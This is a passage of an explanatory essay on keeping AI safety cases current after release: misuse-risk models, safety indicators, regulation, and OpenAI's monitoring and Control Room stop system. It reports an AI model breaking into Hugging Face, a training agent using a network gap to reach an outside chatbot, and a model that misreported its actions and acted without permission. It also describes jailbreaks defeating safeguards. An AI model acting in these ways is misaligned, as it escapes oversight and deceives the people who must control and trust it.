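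The time attackers are willing to spend is just as uncertain, and knowing the average isn't enough to predict how much a longer evasion time would help. Suppose nine in ten attackers would spend 10 days on average and the remaining one 210 days, which keeps the overall mean at 30. Increasing the evasion time from 40 to 70 days would then reduce the number who finish by only 16%, compared with 63% in the original example, because almost everyone still trying by that point is very persistent.

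Clymer and colleagues call their model a toy with highly uncertain inputs, but they think it is generally better than no model. A developer who doubles the number of attempts, the damage and the chance of success to be cautious will get a risk estimate eight times as high. Clymer and colleagues warn that such estimates can "cry wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily.

Clymer and colleagues' argument is hardest to make for harms that need only a few requests or little time. If one afternoon with a jailbroken assistant is enough, even daily repairs come too late, and they leave this problem open. The argument is also hard to make when many routes lead to the same harm, because a set of test requests may miss some.

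The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* mentions two alternatives to relying on safeguards. A developer can try to show that the model isn't capable enough to add much risk even without them, or society can become better at withstanding attacks, for example by securing critical infrastructure. In the uplift model, greater resilience would lower the damage from each successful attempt or the chance that an attempt succeeds. These approaches are especially relevant to models with downloadable weights, which the safety case doesn't cover.

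Researchers also disagree about whether safety cases will do much to make advanced AI safer, according to *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, which collects the views of people who work on them. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. The danger is that a company decides to release a model and then writes a safety case to justify the decision.

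Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, partly agree. In their field, safety engineering, critics use the term "paper safety" for documents that merely approve what a company has already done. But they think a proper safety case prevents this, because engineers collect the evidence throughout development. For example, an aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions made while designing it, and test flights are only one part of the argument for its safety. They think most safety cases for advanced AI concentrate too much on release.

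That criticism only partly applies to Clymer and colleagues, who continue testing after release but say little about choices during training. Feakins and colleagues also describe an alternative to a fixed threshold. British safety law often requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means that a company must keep reducing a risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A company whose uplift is 0.9 against a fixed limit of 1.5 could stop there, but the British standard would require it to make a cheap repair that brought the uplift down to 0.5.

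### Keeping the argument up to date

A safety case holds only while its assumptions are true. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, Anthropic said in 2026, citing a 186-page risk report, that it had no need to pause its most capable models as long as its safety measures held. Relying on that claim requires a way to tell when the measures have stopped holding. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists when and how to update a safety case after release among the questions that still need research.

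Engineers who work on self-driving vehicles and aircraft use safety performance indicators for this purpose. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) explains how a safety standard for autonomous vehicles uses the term. Some indicators count harm that has already happened, such as collisions. Others give earlier warning, such as the number of pedestrians a single sensor fails to detect. Ride quality matters to passengers but isn't a safety indicator.

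Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, define an indicator as a measurement with a threshold and a stated exposure. Their example is an aircraft that uses a camera and a neural network to steer itself along a runway. One safeguard switches the vision system off when it becomes unreliable. The safeguard worked in 24 of 32 tests (75%), and its indicator allows at most two failures in ten runs.

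Suppose the operators let the vision system run for longer before switching it off, because this clears the runway faster. The safeguard then fails in four of the next ten runs under the original rule. Denney and Pai add these results to the earlier tests, for a total of 30 successes in 42, or 71%. They also raise their estimate of how often the runway markings are hard to see. The estimated chance of running off the side of the runway rises from 1.6 to 2.4 per 100,000 runs. That is 1.49 times the approved level, although the aircraft's official risk category stays the same.

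If the operators also delay emergency braking, the estimate rises to 24 per 100,000, or 15 times the approved level. This exceeds the safety target even if no aircraft has left the runway. Denney and Pai call such a gradual loss of safety margins "practical drift". It's easy to miss because each change improves performance and seems harmless.

The numbers are only illustrative, but they show two difficulties with indicators. First, ten runs are too few. Even if the safeguard still worked exactly 75% of the time, 47% of such batches would contain more than two failures and set off a false alarm. Second, adding new results to old ones hides a sudden change. The last ten runs suggest a success rate of 60%, but including the 32 earlier tests of a stricter version of the safeguard raises the estimate to 71%.

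For the misuse safety case, a developer could track indicators like these:

| Assumption | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Evading the safeguards takes at least 40 days | Anyone does it in less |
| Repairs take at most a month | A repair takes longer |
| About ten people a year make a serious attempt | Investigators find more than 15 in a year |
| The red team is better than novice attackers | Outsiders find a jailbreak that the red team missed |

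The limit for attempts is 15 because a count with a mean of ten exceeds 15 by chance only about 5% of the time. The last row checks the red team, whose results the developer uses to estimate the evasion time. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) proposes such checks on indicators and calls them meta-SPIs. Without them, a red team that has become bored or fallen behind would make the safeguards look stronger than they are.

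### What companies must do after release

Bengio and colleagues report that the number of companies with published frameworks for managing severe AI risks more than doubled in 2025, to at least 12. These frameworks usually tie safeguards to what a model can do. For example, OpenAI says in its *Preparedness Framework* that it won't release a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until its safeguards sufficiently minimise the associated risks. A model with "Critical" capability needs such safeguards during development too.

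Laws now add duties that continue after a model's release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company intends to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's AI Act. It covers OpenAI's released models and, in some cases, models used internally that might get around human oversight. Companies can also follow the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act.

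Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that under the EU rules, OpenAI reconsiders its safety report on each model at least every six months. It must update the report sooner if the model's capabilities change materially or new connections to other software raise the risk. OpenAI also reviews the whole framework at least once a year. It has a plan for investigating and containing incidents, and an automated alert, an employee's report or a user's complaint can start that process.

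A six-month review would be too slow for the simulated jailbreak, which pushes the risk over the threshold in three months. The duty to update early matters more in practice, but it works only if the developer notices the change. The triggers Blockport describes are changes to the model and its connections. A new jailbreak changes neither, so the incident plan would have to deal with it. Six months is also long compared with the life of a model. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and GPT-6.2 in November, with GPT-6 Astra in between.

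It isn't yet clear how strictly authorities will enforce these duties. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking the California law when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The allegation might become the first test of the law, and a violation could lead to millions of dollars in fines. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied.

### Thirty-five seconds

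OpenAI set itself much shorter deadlines after one of its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face in July 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the rules as of August, which call for an alert within 30 minutes of a sign of trouble. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

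An incident on 20 September tested this system. An agent in training found a gap in the network settings and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The table compares OpenAI's response with its targets.

| Step | Target | 20 September |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the problem and raise an alert | 30 minutes | Within 15 minutes |
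| Start a human review | None given | 3 minutes later |
| Pause the job unless it is a false alarm | 30 minutes after the alert | About 2.5 hours later |
| Stop output after an order to halt | 35 seconds (from November) | Not reported |

Detection was fast, but stopping the job took much longer than the August rules seem to allow. In November, OpenAI introduced a central system, Control Room, that stops jobs faster. OpenAI's *Control Room* states that the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop a research job. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains that every job has an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks whether that job still has permission to continue. Stopping can take up to 35 seconds because the software stores recent permissions for a short time. If Control Room fails, all output stops.

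The 35 seconds start only after a person or an automatic monitor decides to stop the job. If most of the two and a half hours in September was spent deciding what to do, a faster switch would have saved little time. OpenAI has therefore also made the system stop a job automatically when a monitor detects that a model in training has reached the internet. These stops will sometimes interrupt harmless work, but a research job can usually restart.

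Control Room covers only research, so the 35-second figure does not measure how fast OpenAI can end misuse of ChatGPT. Raj reports that the company has separate systems for taking down public models. The decision to use them is much harder, because taking down a model would cut off every user to stop a few. After release, OpenAI relies more on finding and investigating harmful users. AI agents and human reviewers look for signs of cyberattacks and biological misuse, and they can combine evidence from several accounts. This may catch an attacker who spreads a long project over many harmless-looking requests, but it is less useful against someone who needs a single answer.

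### Holding back a model that got worse

The safest time to act on a worsening rate is before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. OpenAI has also started to require safety cases, and Raj reports that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved one. These safety cases are probably less rigorous than the name suggests, since OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases of the kind used in aviation or nuclear power an "aspirational north star".

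In the autumn, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, reported that the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about which actions it had taken, and that it more often went ahead with a task without asking the user for permission. OpenAI planned to train the same base model further and use it for later versions.

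This decision used the change in risk from one model to the next, which is often easier to measure than the absolute risk because the developer can run the same tests on both models without estimating how many people will attempt misuse or how much damage they would do. But a developer who only compares each model with the last one can miss a slow decline in safety, so they should also compare each candidate with a fixed older version.
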